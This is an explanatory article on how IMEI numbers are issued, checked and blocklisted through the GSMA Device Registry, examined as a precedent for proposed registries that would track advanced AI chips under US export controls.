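# Phone IMEI registries and stolen-device blocklists as a precedent for registering AI chips

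## What a phone registry is, and why it is compared with an AI chip registry

A phone registry is a database of mobile phones' identity numbers. Network operators check it to decide whether a phone may use their service, and insurers, police forces and second-hand dealers also look phones up in it. Each number, called an IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), has 15 digits and identifies one phone, or another device with a cellular connection, to a network. Operators set up these registries mainly to make stolen phones useless, and some governments have since used them to control imports and collect taxes. More recently, researchers and legislators who want to keep track of advanced AI chips have proposed a registry for those chips. The phone system offers a precedent because it is one of the few attempts to number and check a mass-market device across borders.

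### The subscriber and the device

A phone on a network has two identities, one for the subscriber and one for the handset. The subscriber's identity is stored on the SIM (subscriber identity module), the small chip card that an operator issues with an account. The SIM holds an account number, the IMSI, and a secret key. The network uses the number to find the account to bill and the key to confirm that the SIM is genuine. The handset's identity is the IMEI. The manufacturer puts it in the handset, and it stays the same when the owner changes SIM, telephone number or operator.

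This separation is convenient for customers and also for thieves. Oracle's *Equipment Identity Register Overview*, a manual for network software, describes the simplest case. Someone takes out an ordinary subscription, buys a cheap handset, steals a better one and moves the SIM across. The SIM and account are valid, so the operator can't tell from them that the phone is stolen. Cancelling the victim's SIM stops the thief from making calls on the victim's account, but the thief still has a working phone. Oracle adds that organised groups steal entire shipments from warehouses. Those phones may have no victim's SIM to cancel. To keep stolen phones off its network, the operator has to refuse service to the device itself.

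ETSI's *International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (1994), part of the GSM digital mobile standard that began in Europe, defines the IMEI's main purpose as making it possible to act against stolen equipment and against equipment that a network cannot tolerate for technical reasons. It made manufacturers responsible for giving each phone a unique IMEI, physically securing the number inside the handset and keeping detailed records of what they had produced and delivered.

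A SIM proves its identity with a secret key, while a phone only reports its IMEI, and this difference matters for everything built on the IMEI. The 1994 text relied on physical protection to prevent false IMEIs and did not require proof that the IMEI a phone reports is its own.

### Blocklists, allowlists and checkpoints

A blocklist names the devices to refuse, and all others get in. Shop terminals treat bank cards this way, declining those reported missing and accepting the rest. With an allowlist, only the listed devices get in, like guests at a wedding.

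Either kind of list has no effect without a checkpoint, a place where someone can check a device's identity and refuse it, such as the counter of a used-phone shop. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a service called Device Check that lets recyclers, insurers and police check whether a phone has been reported stolen before they buy it, according to GSMA's *IMEI Database*. Customs posts and repair centres can also serve as checkpoints. The mobile network is the strongest checkpoint, because a phone has to connect to it every day and loses most of its use if no network will accept it.

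The choice between a blocklist and an allowlist determines who is harmed by a mistake. Under a blocklist, a stolen phone keeps working until somebody reports it, and a thief can then get it working again by changing its IMEI to almost any other number. An allowlist makes this harder because the new number must already be on the list, but a traveller's legal phone may not work if nobody has registered it.

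ETSI's standard offered both. Its "white list" holds the number series permitted for use, its "black list" holds the equipment to bar, and its "grey list" covers devices that the network admits but tracks. The current version, *Use of the equipment identity register*, which 3GPP maintains, calls these the allowed, prohibited and tracked lists but is otherwise almost the same. If a phone is on the black list or absent from the white list, the network must end the call or the attempt to connect, except for emergency calls. Both versions leave the use of the lists to the operators' discretion, so it is up to operators, or their governments, whether to use them to refuse stolen phones.

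### From operators' tool to state register

The idea is older than the 1994 document, which ETSI derived from the papers of CEPT, the conference of European postal and telecommunications administrations. In those years, each country's government type-approval body examined new phone models before they went on sale and issued the leading digits of the IMEI along with its approval. The GSMA took over issuing these digits from 2000. Today a manufacturer applies to the GSMA for a code for each model, and the GSMA checks the application before granting one. GSMA's *IMEI Allocation and Approval Process* (2025) lists preventing duplicates among its overriding principles.

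At first, each operator blocked phones only on its own network. An operator keeps its blocklist in an Equipment Identity Register (EIR), a database that its network checks when a phone tries to connect. One operator's EIR does not block phones on other networks, so a thief could sell a blocked phone to a competitor's customer. GSMA's *IMEI Database Overview* (2014) describes the solution, a central database through which operators share their blocklists so that a phone blocked on one network is also blocked on the others, even with a different SIM. The GSMA used to call this database the Central Equipment Identity Register but now calls it the Device Registry. Governments have since adopted the older name, usually shortened to CEIR, for their own national databases. Insurers and manufacturers can also report stolen phones to the Device Registry, and operators that belong to the GSMA can connect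 to it for free.

Operators do not have to connect to the exchange. The GSMA "strongly encourages" them to, but it cannot require it. A blocked phone therefore keeps its value wherever operators have not joined, which gives thieves a reason to export it. Countries that build a shared register for all their own operators face the same problem. In its SG.18 specification, the GSMA judges that such registers have limited effect on theft if they work in isolation, so it lets them link to its international database.

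Some states later used their registers for more than blocking stolen phones. Besides the IMEI, a national database can record the subscriber number tied to the phone, the identity document of the person who registered it, and the importer. A government can use these records to block phones that were not stolen but were imported without approval or without payment of duty. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that phones in Pakistan not approved by the telecommunications authority would lose cellular service after 20 October unless their IMEI had been verified by then.

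This was a larger change than it may look. A theft blocklist relies on victims to report their stolen phones, but neither the holder nor the seller of a smuggled phone has a reason to report it. The state has to find smuggled phones without anyone's help, and the obvious way is to block every phone it has not approved.

### The case for numbering AI chips

Export controls restrict which buyers and countries may receive a product. The United States applies them to advanced AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, mainly to keep the best ones out of China. The controls are weakest after the first sale. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Standard, December 2026) describes a recurring problem in which intermediaries divert legally exported chips to China. The think tank CNAS (2023) expected smuggling to become larger and more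 organised, partly because Chinese demand for computing power would rise as AI systems improved, and partly because the gap would widen between the chips legally sold in China and those available elsewhere.

A chip registry is meant to track who holds a chip after its first sale. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an international registry in which each chip has a unique identifier and its holders report transfers to a ledger. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk outlined a similar registry, with entries for damaged and retired chips, and pointed out that manufacturers already mark their chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. The comparison with phone registries applies to these records of who holds each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey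 of verification methods, treats logs of what chips are computing as a different kind of registry, and warns that operators could probably falsify the less detailed logs.

The US Congress is considering a registry of AI chips. Its *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and current end-user of each controlled chip. The House of Representatives' version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would also allow this record without requiring it. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

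### The search for a precedent

Advocates of tracking AI chips have been looking for precedents since at least October 2022, when Cullen O'Keefe, in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, asked for examples of regimes that record who possesses each numbered item and punish undeclared transfers. He suggested fissile material, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate, and commenters added controlled drugs, military equipment and paper share certificates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, the research group Convergence Analysis said that chip registration had been widely discussed but that there was little research on it, especially on its precedents. The group suggested as precedents US arms-export rules and the rule that extends US controls to some foreign-made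 goods. It found no precedent for the United States enforcing the reporting of transfers between two foreign organisations.

Most of these parallels are flawed because the things involved are few, heavily guarded, or stay in one country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the tracking of satellite ownership at Intelsat, the satellite operator, as a useful parallel for chips, but concedes that AI chips are produced by the million, are easy to carry, and have a wide range of civilian uses. All of that is also true of phones. Every phone has a number, people resell phones across borders, and somebody usually stands to gain from hiding where a phone came from.

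Phones meet O'Keefe's own criteria less well. He wanted a physical object of economic importance with both civilian and military uses, and a regime that requires registration of ownership and every transfer, with penalties for failing to register. Phones meet the first part, but the GSMA's list only records devices to refuse and does not follow a phone from owner to owner. Only some state registers come close to doing that. Car registration is a better model for a complete record of holders. Phones instead provide evidence of how well a device's identifying number stays reliable when millions of people handle the device and some of them want the number to be wrong.

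A phone also needs admission to a network that somebody else owns. A data centre can run its chips without an outside party's permission, so a chip registry has no ready equivalent of the phone system's best checkpoint. The House text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. However, careful record-keeping is far more affordable for chips than for handsets, because chips have few makers and a high unit price. According to *Asterisk*, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make advanced AI chips in 2023, and the leading models cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each.

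Four questions about the phone system are therefore relevant to chips. Who issues the identity, and can that body prevent two devices from sharing one? Who checks it, and what obliges them to? How do people fake it, given that a phone only reports its number? And what did enforcement achieve? The last is the hardest to answer, because operators and ministries publish counts of blocked phones, which can rise for years without any fall in thefts.

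## How IMEI numbers are issued

The GSMA, through organisations it appoints, issues the first eight digits of a phone's IMEI, known as the Type Allocation Code (TAC). The company that receives the code then numbers each of its phones without further involvement from the GSMA. The GSMA can therefore prevent two companies from receiving the same range of numbers, but it relies on each company not to use a number twice within its range.

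### The parts of the number

An IMEI has 15 digits, divided into three parts. A July 2017 leaflet on the GSMA's services gives the sample 86 916102 991292 0.

| Digits in the sample | Part | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 86916102 | TAC, for the model | An organisation appointed by the GSMA |
| 991292 | Serial number, for the individual device | The company that received the TAC |
| 0 | Check digit | Nobody chooses it; it follows from the other 14 digits |

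The GSMA calls the organisations that issue TACs "reporting bodies". The first two digits of a TAC identify the issuer. Teltonika Networks' *Quectel BG96 TAC 86240706*, which reproduces the TAC certificate of a cellular modem, lists four reporting bodies. CTIA (01) and TIA (99) are American trade associations, BABT (35) is a British approvals body, and TAF (86) is a Chinese industry association. The number on the GSMA's leaflet starts with 86, so TAF issued its TAC.

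The serial number runs from 000000 to 999999, so one TAC covers at most a million devices. A model that sells 30 million units needs at least 30 TACs. A company that makes only 500 trackers for lorries still takes up a whole TAC, with its million serial numbers, which helps explain why the GSMA counts preserving the supply of numbers among its overriding principles.

A 16-digit version, the IMEISV, replaces the check digit with a two-digit software version number. In 3GPP's *International Mobile Station Equipment Identity, Software Version Number and Permanent Equipment Identifier*, the security requirements cover the TAC and the serial number but not the two software digits. A software update can therefore change the last two digits of the IMEISV, while the first 14 should stay the same for the life of the phone.

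### From application to serial number

The GSMA sets out the procedure in a document called TS.06 and published version 28.1 of it in September 2025. Under version 27.0, a brand owner first registers and proves that it is a legitimate organisation, then applies for each model separately. Judging by the Quectel certificate, an applicant declares the brand, model name, marketing name, number of SIM slots and number of IMEIs per device.

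If the application succeeds, the company receives a TAC and assigns the serial numbers itself. 3GPP requires it to assign them in sequence, which makes them easy to guess. Somebody who has seen one phone's IMEI can be fairly sure that the next serial number also belongs to a real phone of the same model.

An applicant for a TAC doesn't have to show that the model complies with any country's regulations, according to the notes on the certificate that Teltonika Networks reproduces. Keeping the code separate from government approval is practical because the code has to work worldwide, and a model may be approved in one country and rejected in another. But a customs officer can't use a valid TAC to determine whether a shipment of phones is legal to sell, and needs a national list of approved products instead.

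A TAC may also describe a component instead of a finished product. Quectel's BG96 is a modem that other manufacturers build into their own equipment, and according to the certificate, the finished product might not use all the SIMs or IMEIs that the modem supports. Looking up the TAC of a smart meter or vehicle tracker may therefore return only the name of the modem and its maker.

### The check digit

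The last digit comes from the Luhn formula, which payment cards also use. 3GPP's *Representation of IMEI* applies it to the first 14 digits. In the GSMA's sample, those digits are 8 6 9 1 6 1 0 2 9 9 1 2 9 2.

The first step is to double every second digit, starting with the second. The digits 6, 1, 1, 2, 9, 2 and 2 become 12, 2, 2, 4, 18, 4 and 4. The next step is to add up all the single digits, counting 12 as 1 + 2 and 18 as 1 + 8. The doubled digits contribute 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 28, and the other seven contribute 8 + 9 + 6 + 0 + 9 + 1 + 9 = 42, for a total of 70. The check digit is the amount needed to bring the total up to a multiple of ten. Since 70 is already a multiple of ten, the check digit is 0.

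Suppose a clerk at an operator types the second digit as 5 instead of 6. Doubling 5 gives 10, which counts as 1 instead of 3, so the total falls to 68. The check digit should then be 2, but the number ends in 0, so the software can reject it. The formula detects every single-digit error, because no such error changes the total by a multiple of ten. It also detects swaps of two neighbouring digits, except 0 and 9. Swapping those leaves the total the same, because 0 adds 0 and 9 adds 9 whether doubled or not.

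The check digit helps catch errors when people copy IMEIs by hand. A theft victim may call the operator and read the number off the phone's box, and one wrong digit could lead the operator to block a stranger's phone.

The check digit does not protect against deliberate fakes. The formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone can calculate a correct check digit for any 14 digits. If a forger raises the last digit of the sample's serial number from 2 to 3, the total becomes 72 and the new check digit is 8, giving 86916102 991293 8, which is as well formed as the original. Even a forger who picks the last digit at random will be right one time in ten.

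### Several SIMs, repairs and test devices

Under the GSMA's rules, a phone that takes several SIMs has several IMEIs, so the TAC certificate records the number of SIM slots and the number of IMEIs separately. If both IMEIs of a two-SIM phone come from the same TAC, that TAC's million numbers cover only 500,000 phones.

A phone with two SIM slots has two IMEIs, which complicates enforcement. If a victim reports only one, the thief may still be able to use the phone through the other slot. A database that lists both IMEIs without linking them will count the phone as two devices, so official totals of blocked or registered IMEIs can overstate the number of phones.

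When a repair requires writing an IMEI afresh, for instance because the workshop has replaced the main circuit board, the phone must get a new IMEI and never the old one, even though to the owner it is still the same phone. Reusing the old number would be riskier, because a workshop that could write it onto a new board would have a tool for writing any chosen number, and a thief could use the same tool to clone phones.

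The repair rule breaks the link between a phone and its earlier records. The new number does not match the box, the receipt, the insurance policy or any state register in which the owner has entered the phone. Unless the repairer records the old and new numbers together and passes them on, an honest owner can end up with a phone that looks unregistered. A register that tracks individual devices over several years needs a procedure for handling these changes, but a simple blocklist mostly does not.

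TS.06 provides test IMEIs for prototypes and other test devices, separate from the number ranges for phones on sale. Test devices should not be in shops or in customers' hands, so a network or regulator that finds a test IMEI in either place has reason to be suspicious.

### Ranges issued and devices made

The GSMA records which ranges it has issued, not which devices exist, and this is the system's most important limit. GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026) defines the Device Registry as a list of authorised TACs, the allocation records behind them, and records of devices that somebody has flagged, typically as lost or stolen. A phone that nobody has flagged has no entry of its own.

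If a company receives a TAC, makes 300,000 phones and then discontinues the model, it knows where its serial numbers stop, but the authorisation in the Device Registry still covers all one million. The 700,000 unused numbers have a genuine TAC, and anyone can calculate correct check digits for them. An operator that compares a phone's IMEI with the list of authorised TACs can't distinguish these numbers from those of phones the company made.

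Checking IMEIs against the TAC list is still useful, because cheap counterfeits and badly altered phones sometimes have numbers from ranges that no reporting body ever issued. In 2017 the GSMA urged operators to begin their work against counterfeits and smuggling by blocking these invalid IMEIs. The check misses forged IMEIs that start with a genuine TAC, and a forger can copy those eight digits from any phone of that model.

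The GSMA also cannot guarantee that a number within an issued range belongs to only one phone. When it allocates ranges, it can only ensure that they do not overlap. It tacitly acknowledges this limit in the blocklist records it sends to operators. One version of the record format has a field that marks each IMEI as believed to be unique or as a known or suspected duplicate.

Organisations that need information about individual devices have to get it from the manufacturers. The American operator AT&T does this for connected equipment such as meters and trackers. According to AT&T's *International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI)*, one way for a manufacturer to meet the operator's identification requirements is to submit all the IMEIs it has assigned, as a file or through an automated upload. Each entry also names the manufacturer of the finished product, which a TAC issued for a modem may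 not show. AT&T can ask for this because manufacturers want access to its network. AT&T thus gets a list of devices that the GSMA does not have.

Governments want similar information, and in 2026 the GSMA launched a device homologation pilot to provide it. Homologation is the official approval of a product for a national market. *From fragmentation to control* (Modi, 2026), the GSMA's announcement, describes regulators who want better proof of a device's identity because of counterfeiting, fraud and theft. According to *GSMA Device Homologation Pilot Program*, a page by the software supplier Apkudo, the pilot's main purpose is to confirm whether a device with a specific IMEI was manufactured. The system first looks for the TAC in the GSMA's database, then checks with the manufacturer whether it made a device with that IMEI.

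That second question would be unnecessary if the GSMA's own records contained the answer, so the pilot is good evidence of the gap. It also comes from the organisation with the most reason to downplay that gap.

Manufacturers have been wary of handing over their IMEI lists because a complete list would show how many phones of each model a company had made, which competitors would like to know. Under the pilot, the manufacturer keeps the data and regulators get only answers to specific queries. Modi presents this to manufacturers as a way to protect their brands and replace many different national requests with one channel.

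Apkudo expected at least two or three manufacturers and 20 to 30 regulators to take part, and asked each manufacturer for only ten devices. Registration began in June, and the final recommendations were due in September. Testing ten devices per manufacturer is enough to show that a query can travel from a regulator to a manufacturer and back, but not whether manufacturers would answer promptly for hundreds of millions of phones, or whether the obscure brands that worry regulators most would join.

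Even if a manufacturer correctly confirms that it made a phone with a certain IMEI, a clone with the same IMEI would also pass the check. The pilot also covers the manufacturer's own serial number for the device, which could expose a clone whose serial number doesn't match its IMEI, but a forger can copy both. Apkudo calls the process attestation, which in computer security usually means that a device proves its identity with a secret key. Here, the manufacturer vouches for the number without any proof from the phone itself.

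A registry of AI chips would have the same gap if its operator collected only number ranges from manufacturers. To know that a number belongs to a real chip, the operator would need production records for each unit. Asking for these records before the first chip ships is much easier than reconstructing them decades later, as the phone industry is now trying to do.

### Correcting the TAC record

A TAC record also contains a description of the model, which the applicant supplies to the GSMA. 51Degrees, a company that sells its own device data, claims in *type allocation codes* that the GSMA does very little in practice to verify what applicants submit, and that inconsistencies are common. It suggests that smaller vendors may not prioritize accuracy. It also points out that an applicant describes a phone before production begins, sometimes years before it goes on sale, and the specification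 often changes in between.

51Degrees competes with the GSMA, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault. The GSMA has an interest too, because it sells data based on TACs, and its 2017 leaflet advertised their "unrivalled accuracy". The point about timing is the most convincing part of the criticism because it doesn't depend on anybody's honesty or diligence. A description written before production will be wrong after a late design change unless the company amends it.

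TS.06 allows outside parties to challenge data in a TAC record that they believe are wrong, but there is a five-year limit on challenges, and the company that holds the TAC can reject them. This limit is awkward because phones often stay in use for longer, especially in second-hand markets, and modems in meters or vehicles may last for decades. An error that nobody notices in time can remain in the record for as long as the devices are in use.

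A company's right to reject a challenge is the greater weakness. It makes sense if the usual problem is an honest mistake, because the company knows its product best and normally wants the record to be right. But a company that has deliberately misdescribed a model can also reject the correction, so the process can't be relied on to fix deliberate errors.

Some parts of a TAC record are more reliable than others. The most reliable is the fact that a reporting body issued the code, because that body made the entry itself. The company's name is also fairly reliable, since the company had to prove that it was a legitimate organisation before it could apply. The model name and technical features are less reliable, because the company declares them itself and only the challenge process can correct them.

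This is good enough for most commercial uses, where an occasional wrong entry does little harm. Operators look up TACs to plan their networks and send phones the right settings, and dealers use them to estimate what a phone is worth. The record can also justify suspicion, for instance when a phone has one brand on its case and a TAC that belongs to another company. But before seizing a shipment or disconnecting a customer based on a model description, an official should get confirmation from the manufacturer and preferably inspect the phone.

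## How networks check a phone and share blocklists

A network operator must decide whether to provide service using only the number that the phone sends over the radio, because it cannot physically inspect the phone as a customs officer can.

### One connection, step by step

When a customer switches on a phone within range of a 5G network, the phone sends a registration request, which is handled by a part of the network called the AMF (Access and Mobility Management Function). The network uses the secret key on the SIM to confirm the subscription, and the phone and network set up a protected channel. Under 3GPP's *Security requirements and features*, the phone may send its IMEI only once this channel exists, except during emergency registration. The network can then request the IMEI with a message that 3GPP's *Identification procedure* calls an Identity Request, and the phone sends the number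 stored in its memory.

The AMF next queries the operator's EIR. ETSI's *5G; 5G System; Equipment Identity Register Services; Stage 3* (2026) defines the 5G version of this query as an ordinary web request that must contain the equipment number and may also contain the subscriber's identifiers. The EIR replies that the phone is permitted, prohibited or tracked, or that it has no record of the number. The AMF then follows the operator's policy, which in the specification's example is to reject the registration of a phone that is prohibited or unknown.

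When a check returns "unknown", the operator's policy determines how the network treats the phone. An operator that runs a blocklist will want to admit it, while one that runs an allowlist will want to refuse it, even though both can use the same software.

In a 4G network, the MME (Mobility Management Entity) does the job of the AMF, and 3GPP's *MME* sets out a nearly identical exchange. The EIR identifies the phone by the first 14 digits of the IMEI and ignores the fifteenth, the check digit. According to 3GPP, the phone does not transmit the check digit for this check, so the EIR cannot detect a forged IMEI from a wrong check digit. The operator can also have the EIR consider the phone's software version, for example to bar a model only while it runs a faulty release.

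An operator can comply with the 4G and 5G standards without ever checking an IMEI. The 5G specification describes the EIR as optional and lets an operator that has one decide whether to consult it. The 4G specification requires the query only if the operator has configured its MME to make it.

### A number without proof

As in the 1994 standard, nothing in this exchange proves that the IMEI belongs to the phone that sent it. By contrast, 3GPP's security requirements for 5G state that the SIM's secret key must stay in tamper-resistant hardware and never leave it in readable form, and that any calculation using the key must take place inside that hardware.

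The same requirements are much shorter for the equipment number. The phone must store it securely and wait for the protected channel before sending it. The channel makes it hard for an outsider to change the number on its way to the network, but it doesn't help if somebody has already changed the number inside the phone, because the phone will then send the false number.

The industry's tests for new phones do not close this gap. An older 3GPP test specification for 3G phones, also titled *Identification procedure*, checks that a phone sends its IMEI "as stored in the Mobile Equipment" and calls the result the identity that the phone claims. A phone with an altered number would meet this requirement because it sends the number it has stored. For GSM phones, 3GPP's *IMEI Security* requires the IMEI to resist physical, electrical and software tampering after production, but it lists the test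 method as "Not available". Instead, the manufacturer declares that it has taken sufficient steps to ensure that nobody can "economically" change the number, although the cost of changing it can fall after the phone goes on sale.

The operator's own equipment has better protection. ETSI's specification provides for encryption between the AMF and the EIR, and for access tokens showing that the AMF is authorized to query the EIR. These two systems can therefore authenticate each other, but the phone being checked has no way to authenticate itself as a device.

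As a result, the EIR can check whether a number is on the list but not which phone is using it, so two phones with the same IMEI get the same result. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, similarly warns in *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020) that the IMEI's value is compromised if the number is not unique or cannot be relied upon. The check therefore depends on how hard it is to change an IMEI, which the next section examines. A chip registry that relied only on serial numbers reported by a data centre's software would have the same weakness.

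### Who may write to the Device Registry, and who may read it

Operators share their blocklists through the Device Registry, whose rules are in version 9.0 of the GSMA's SG.18 specification. The GSMA must approve every organisation that adds entries. These "contributors" are all commercial entities, and each must own devices, manage device inventories or run a mobile network. A theft victim has to go through an operator, an insurer or another contributor to add an entry.

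Only one type of contributor, which SG.18 calls a Contributor Network Operator, may download the list for blocking. It must be able to check phones continually and must commit to blocking devices that contributors from "multiple countries" have flagged. The wording does not require it to block devices from all countries. Operators without the equipment to block phones may still report thefts, but they cannot download the list. The same applies to insurers, resellers, manufacturers, and companies that manage inventories for them.

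Under these rules, more organisations can list a phone than can act on the listing. This makes sense because operators that can block phones can use reports from those that cannot. However, the number of contributors is therefore a poor guide to how many networks will refuse a stolen phone.

Virtual operators sell mobile service over another company's network. The network's owner may report stolen phones on behalf of a virtual operator only if it controls that company, with a shareholding of at least 51%. An independent virtual operator has to report for itself. If it has not joined, its customers' stolen phones may never be listed in the Device Registry, even though the operator whose network they used takes part.

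A national register can connect as a proxy for several operators if they are all GSMA members and have agreed on the circumstances in which they will report, block and share. They must also explain to the GSMA why they need the shared register instead of separate connections. The register does not fully replace the operators, because each keeps its own identifier and chooses what to download. Operators in the same country can therefore still receive different lists.

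Contributors send their changes as text files of up to 30,000 records. Each record contains an IMEI, an instruction to insert or remove it, and a reason code. It can also include comments and the party that requested the change, such as the police. It has no field for the owner's name. One record can also cover a range of up to 500 consecutive IMEIs, which helps after a warehouse theft because manufacturers number phones in sequence.

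The Device Registry then prepares a separate file for each blocking operator at regular intervals. The file's contents depend on the operator's download profile, a set of preferences the operator chooses through a website. Two operators that belong to the Device Registry can therefore block different phones.

### Reason codes and the right to remove an entry

Every insertion on the blocklist needs a reason code, and each reason code has a matching code for removal.

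| Reason for listing | Code to insert | Code to remove | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or broken | 10 | 18 (repaired) | Any contributor |
| Stolen or lost | 11 | 14 (found) | Any contributor |
| IMEI copied into several phones | 16 | 20 (unique IMEI) | Any contributor |
| Request from a third party, such as the police | 23 | 24 (request to remove) | Blocking operators |
| Fraudulently obtained from the operator | 26 | 27 (validly obtained) | Blocking operators |
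| Court order to block | 28 | 29 (court order to unblock) | Blocking operators |

If a contributor lists a phone as stolen under code 11, it can remove the entry only with code 14. If it tries code 20, the removal fails and the contributor receives an error message about the mismatch. This guards against removing a theft entry because a different problem was resolved. For example, finding that an IMEI is unique after all doesn't show that the owner has recovered the phone.

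A second rule limits who can remove an entry. If one contributor tries to withdraw another contributor's entry, the system ignores the request and reports that the record belongs to somebody else. Without this rule, a careless or corrupt employee at any participating company could clear phones stolen from the customers of all the others. The drawback is that each entry depends on the company that made it to keep it up to date. The codes that SG.18 reserves for the system's own use all concern TACs, so the published procedure has no code that would let the GSMA lift a block on behalf of a contributor that has stopped responding.

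### One phone with two entries

Suppose a customer of a British operator reports a phone stolen, and the operator lists it under code 11. An insurer pays the claim and, as a separate contributor, lists the phone under the same code. The customer finds the phone and tells the operator but not the insurer, so the operator withdraws its entry with code 14.

By SG.18's definitions, the records that the Device Registry sends out would change as follows.

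| Event | Entries for the IMEI | Duplicate flag |
|---|---|---|
| The operator lists the phone | 1 | U, considered unique |
| The insurer lists it as well | 2 | M, several entries |
| The operator withdraws its entry | 1 | U, considered unique |

Only the insurer's entry remains, so the phone should stay blocked. If the customer complains to the operator, the operator can do nothing about that entry. The block is right here because the insurer has paid for the phone and may now own it. If the insurer had instead rejected the claim and forgotten to delete its entry, the block would be wrong, but the Device Registry would contain the same data.

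The example also shows that the duplicate flag is weak evidence that an IMEI has been copied. When the insurer adds its entry, the system accepts it but notifies the insurer of a "suspected duplicate", even though there is only one phone, which two companies have reported for good reasons. The flag changes to D, for a known duplicate, only if at least one contributor has listed the IMEI under code 16. Even then, the Device Registry is repeating a contributor's finding and has not examined any phones.

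Whether the phone stays blocked depends partly on the format in which each operator receives its data. SG.18 offers two formats, and only the second includes the number of remaining entries and the duplicate flag. Some EIRs store only one status per phone and cannot keep track of several contributors. The GSMA includes the number of entries so that the operators of these EIRs can tell when to restore service. If such an operator receives the first format, it gets an instruction to remove the phone but no indication that the insurer's entry still stands. It may then unblock the phone too early, unless its software keeps a separate record for each contributor.

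### The same phone abroad

Now suppose the customer sells the phone to a trader, who exports it to a country whose operators do not download British entries. A buyer there inserts a local SIM. The phone sends its true IMEI, since nobody has had a reason to change it. The local EIR has no entry for that IMEI, so an operator that runs a blocklist admits the phone. If the operator also checks the first eight digits against the GSMA's list of authorised TACs, the phone still passes, because its TAC is genuine.

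The operators in that country may even be members of the Device Registry. In an interview apparently from 2025, Jason Smith, a head of services at the GSMA, told Mobile News' *Fighting Back* that some participating operators download only part of the shared blocklist, so phones stolen in certain countries still work on their networks. Other operators do not report thefts, or do not block phones that others report. Some countries' national systems are not connected to the Device Registry, and Smith gave Pakistan's as an example.

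The GSMA expects operators to leave out some blocklist entries. Countries define fraud differently, so under SG.18, the GSMA expects operators to use code 26, which marks phones obtained from an operator by fraud, only within a country where the operators have agreed on the conditions for using it. It does not expect operators elsewhere to download these entries. A phone obtained with a false identity in one country can therefore work in another, even if every operator follows the specification.

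In the same interview, Smith said 134 operators in 44 countries participated in the exchange, along with more than 50 other contributors. He put the worldwide total at about 800 operators, so roughly one in six takes part. Participation is strong in the Americas and Western Europe, with large gaps in parts of Asia and Africa. In September 2019 slides, GSMA (2019) reported more than 120 operators in 40 countries, so the exchange gained at most 14 operators and four countries in about six years.

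Counting operators understates coverage if the participants are larger than average. Smith said that the exchange helps to protect over a billion users, but that is still a minority, since the 2019 slides put the number of mobile connections worldwide at more than eight billion. The count also overstates coverage, because it treats an operator that blocks phones from every country the same as one that blocks phones from only some. Smith works for the organisation that runs the exchange, but he was arguing for wider participation, so he had little reason to exaggerate the gaps. A later section covers whether blocking has reduced theft where coverage is good.

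The GSMA's proposed remedy is to rely less on operators. Many phones now contain an eSIM, a built-in SIM onto which the customer downloads an account. Each eSIM has a 32-digit number, the EID. The GSMA plans a blocklist of EIDs so that operators, or the companies that run the download servers, can refuse to deliver an account to a stolen phone. This would work even if the operator had no EIR, but it would not by itself stop a phone that also accepts a removable SIM. Progress has been slow. The GSMA's 2019 slides listed eSIM-based blocking as under investigation, and in the later interview Smith still expected it to be introduced within the next year.

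A chip registry that relied on foreign governments or data centres to refuse listed chips would face the same problem. Most of the world's phone operators have not joined, even though the service is free for members and hardly anyone publicly opposes its purpose of stopping theft. Export controls are much more contentious.

### Wrongful listing and redress

Some entries are wrong from the start. The GSMA lets contributors leave out the check digit, which can help catch a miscopied number. A mistake in the last number of a range could affect hundreds of phones, although the Device Registry stores each phone's number separately and the contributor can correct them one at a time. In 2019, the GSMA reported 1.2 million records of lost and stolen phones a month. At that volume, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 1,200 wrong entries a month.

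Copied numbers cause a different kind of wrongful block, because an accurate entry can still harm the wrong person. If a thief's phone has the same IMEI as an honest customer's, blocking that number cuts off both phones. Code 16 covers this situation, but it puts the shared number on the blocklist, which cannot exempt the original phone.

An operator may be able to make an exception on its own network for an honest customer whose phone has a shared IMEI. Under 3GPP's specifications, the 4G query can include the subscriber's account number for whatever purpose the operator chooses. The operator could use this number to accept the shared IMEI only with the honest customer's SIM. The phone would then keep working at home, but only with that SIM, and might still lose service when the customer travels or changes operator.

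Allegations of fraud raise a question of fairness as well as accuracy, because the operator that believes it has lost a phone to fraud also decides whether the evidence is good enough, and later whether to reclassify the phone as validly obtained. Before using code 26, the operator must have documents or other evidence that supports the allegation on its face, and enough evidence to file a police complaint, though it does not have to file one.

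SG.18 is a specification for companies that exchange data, and it contains no procedure for an owner who wants to challenge an entry. An operator's complaints department, a regulator or a court may still be able to help. But the contributor that made the entry has to remove it, because the system will reject a removal by anyone else.

The owner first needs to find that contributor. If the owner's operator uses the list to block phones, it may be able to trace the contributor, because the records it downloads identify the organisation behind each entry. An operator that only reports thefts can't download the list, so it may not be able to help. The public lookup services that the GSMA was promoting in 2019 aimed to give customers a yes or no about a phone's status, which is useful before a purchase but doesn't show whom to contact about a mistake.

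A person who bought the exported phone in good faith is in a harder position than the victim of a typing error. The phone works until its owner takes a job in Britain or a local operator changes its download profile. The insurer considers the entry correct and has no reason to withdraw it. The buyer may have a claim against the trader, who is probably in another country and may have known nothing about the insurance claim. A court order may not unblock the phone directly, because code 29 reverses only a block that a court ordered. A judge who sided with the buyer would have to make the insurer withdraw its entry under code 14.

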